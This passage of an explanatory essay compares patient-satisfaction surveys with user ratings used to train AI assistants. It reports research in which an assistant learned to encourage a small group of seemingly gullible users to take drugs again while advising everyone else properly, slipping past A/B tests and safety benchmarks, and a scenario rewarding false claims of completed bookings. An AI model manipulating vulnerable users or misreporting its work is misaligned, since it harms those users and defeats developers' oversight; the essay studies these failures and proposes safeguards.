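In another scenario, users told the assistant they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. The researchers had a small minority of users reward the assistant for encouraging them, and gave each of these users a background description that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice.

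Such a model could easily pass an A/B test. If 98% of users get the same advice as before, the averages hardly change, and the other 2% give higher ratings. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase either. Someone who read 100 random conversations would probably see at least one affected user, but would still have to notice that the advice was wrong for that person.

The results don't show how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues say their simulated feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting, and the descriptions gave the assistant unusually clear clues about which users it could exploit. Real users reveal less at once, though an assistant that remembers past conversations may learn a lot about them. The booking scenario is more realistic, because any user can reward an assistant for claiming to have done something the user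 can't check.

Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so those tests could mislead a developer who relies on them. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the assistant then learned subtler forms of manipulation.

### Antibiotics and pain questions

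Medicine has a long record of people who depend on ratings being able to raise them by giving patients what they want, and of what happens as a result. For example, some patients with coughs and colds hope for an antibiotic prescription, even though antibiotics don't help with most of these illnesses.

On average, an antibiotic prescription may make little difference to ratings. In *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations*, US veterans with respiratory infections scored their satisfaction at 67.7 points if they received an antibiotic and 66.9 if they didn't. After adjustment, the difference was 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 3.3, which makes a large average effect unlikely.

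The results differ for patients who wanted the drug. *Effects of patient beliefs regarding the need for antibiotics and prescribing outcomes* (Cziner, Park and colleagues, 2023) studied 2,710 urgent-care visits and found that a prescription affected satisfaction among patients with medium or high expectations of needing one, but not among the rest. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* found a similar pattern among outpatients with a cough in several countries. Although 95% of patients were satisfied, those who had hoped for antibiotics were less likely to be satisfied without them.

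Other studies link antibiotics to higher ratings more generally. In *Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough*, Chinese patients who received antibiotics had 2.8 times the odds of being more satisfied, although the study couldn't show that they recovered faster. *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a review, reports lower satisfaction at practices that prescribe few antibiotics, but higher satisfaction among patients who received information and reassurance. A doctor who offers these may therefore be able to refuse antibiotics without losing much approval. These studies observed ordinary care rather than assigning prescriptions at random, so differences between patients could explain some of the results.

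For AI assistants, the average size of the effect matters less than its concentration among people who hope for a particular answer. A doctor can raise her ratings by prescribing antibiotics to patients who hope for them, without changing how she treats anyone else. In the cough study, patients who hoped for antibiotics had 2.5 times the odds of getting a prescription. An assistant can often infer from the wording of a request which answer the user hopes for, and training on ratings would reward it for giving that answer.

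#### Questions about pain

The link to money was more direct for pain. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* describes how Medicare adjusts hospital payments according to several quality measures, some of which come from the national hospital survey HCAHPS. According to *Virtual reality for management of pain in hospitalized patients*, two of the survey's questions covered how often the patient's pain was well controlled and how often staff did "everything they could" to help with it.

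A doctor who thinks a patient has had enough opioids could reasonably worry about the second question. After complaints that the questions might encourage overprescribing, Medicare stopped counting the answers towards payment and later dropped questions about pain from the survey.

It is much less clear that the questions caused overprescribing. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* describes the evidence on adult patients as mixed, with some studies finding a link between pain treatment and ratings and others finding none. Hospitals also faced other pressures to treat pain. In 2001, the body that accredits US hospitals introduced standards for pain management, and hospitals came to regard pain as a "fifth vital sign" alongside measures such as blood pressure.

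Two small studies suggest that hospitals can prescribe fewer opioids without lowering patient satisfaction. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, found no change in satisfaction after a hospital cut its prescriptions for hip surgery. But only 25 of their 113 patients had surgery after the change, so the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. *Postoperative Opioid Prescription Size and Patient-reported Consumption Following Gender-affirming Mastectomy* found no significant difference in satisfaction between patients who took opioids and those who didn't. But 83.3% of patients gave the top score and the rest gave the one below it, so a ceiling effect may have hidden a difference.

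Even if opioids have no effect on ratings, tying payment to ratings can still distort care, because doctors may believe that refusing to prescribe them will lower their scores. A training algorithm reinforces only answers that do raise the score, so it is less prone than a hospital to distortions caused by mistaken beliefs. But it also optimizes the score more thoroughly, because no professional duty counts against the score unless the developer builds one into the reward.

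Dropping a question entirely also loses useful information, as the survey's history shows. When Medicare stopped counting the answers towards payment, hospitals no longer had a financial reason to chase better answers but could still learn from them. Once the questions were gone, nobody could use the survey to tell which hospitals left patients in pain.

### Safeguards

Thumbs-down ratings are most useful for finding faults, provided that somebody reviews the answer before the rating affects training. If the answer was wrong, an engineer can write a better one and add it to the model's training examples. If the answer was right but unwelcome, she should change at most the wording. Training a model simply to avoid thumbs-down ratings would again teach it to agree with users, because agreeing is a good way to avoid complaints.

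Positive ratings can help a developer choose between answers that are already good enough. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. With the lunch-delivery plan, the developer would first discard every comment that hides the cash problem, then use users' ratings to choose the comment that explains it most kindly. If the first step misses a comment that hides the problem, that comment can still be chosen for its charm.

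Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a user's false belief. In the example at the start of this section, a penalty of 0.1 would exactly cancel the advantage of the agreeable answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They didn't test the penalty in practice, and it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

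The developer should keep some measures out of the reward. Good candidates are ratings from users who have since learned how things turned out, experts' fact-checks, and users' reports of whether the assistant pointed out a problem with their plan. If thumbs ratings rise while these measures get worse, the new model is probably pleasing users in ways that harm them.

A measure can lose its independence even if nobody trains on it. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and releases the one with the best result, that result will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, because it was the luckiest of the ten. Testing the winner again on new users removes this error. Using the same test for every release is riskier, because the developer will gradually favour whatever scores well on that test.

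Averages also need to be supplemented with a closer look at the users most likely to be misled. The developer could read extra conversations in which people seem dependent on the assistant, ask it to confirm a decision they have already made, or rely on it for a task whose result they can't see. For the last group, the developer can check the system's records to see whether the assistant did what it claimed.

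Finally, someone must have the authority to stop a release because of a qualitative warning. This works best if testers write down their concerns before anyone sees the A/B results, since a vague impression is easy to dismiss once the numbers look good. Testers should also know what to look for. OpenAI's testers noticed that something seemed off with GPT-4o, but they might have made a stronger case if they had been told to look for sycophancy.

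Such a rule will delay some good models, because testers may object to any change in an assistant they know well. One episode can't show how often they are right. A developer can find out by recording every warning, including those it overruled, and checking a few months later which ones mattered.

### Which findings from patient surveys carry over

The table below shows whether each of the main findings about patient surveys applies to the three uses of ratings. "Comparing versions" assumes an A/B test in which the developer assigns users at random. The entries on training are the least certain, because few developers have published experiments like Meta's.

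| Finding about patients | Comparing versions | Finding faults | Training | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most give high scores | Partly | Hardly | Yes | A ceiling makes small gains harder to detect, but complaints still stand out. In training, tone can decide between answers that users find equally good. |
| Expectations affect satisfaction | Hardly | Partly | Yes | Both versions get users with the same expectations. Some complaints reflect unrealistic hopes, and a model can learn to say what each user hoped to hear. |
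| Satisfied patients still report problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | An overall rating leaves out particular faults, whatever its use. |
| Some hold back criticism | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Users have less to fear from an assistant than from a doctor, and the experiments on politeness to computers are old and small. |
| Those who reply differ from those who don't | Yes | Hardly | Yes | A new version can change who clicks. One unusual user can still reveal a real fault, but training follows the tastes of people who click. |
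| Some groups rate more harshly | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Random assignment balances the groups, and a harsh user lowers the predicted rating of every answer to her request. The problem returns when comparing different companies' products. |
| Averages can rank doctors when single ratings are noisy | Yes, if any bias is equal | No | No | An average doesn't show which answer failed, and training exploits any bias that averaging leaves behind. |
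| Patients and trained observers often disagree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Users don't mark down errors they can't see. |
| Satisfaction and health can diverge | Probably | Probably | Probably | Users often rate advice before they know whether it worked. The medical evidence conflicts, and few studies have followed assistants' users. |
| Patients who hoped for antibiotics are less satisfied without them | Partly | Yes | Yes | An average can hide the effect, some complaints are about correct answers, and a model can learn which users want agreement. |
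| Linking scores to payment may distort care | No | No | Probably | Reading a score doesn't change the model. Training acts on the score directly, with no doctor's judgement in between. |
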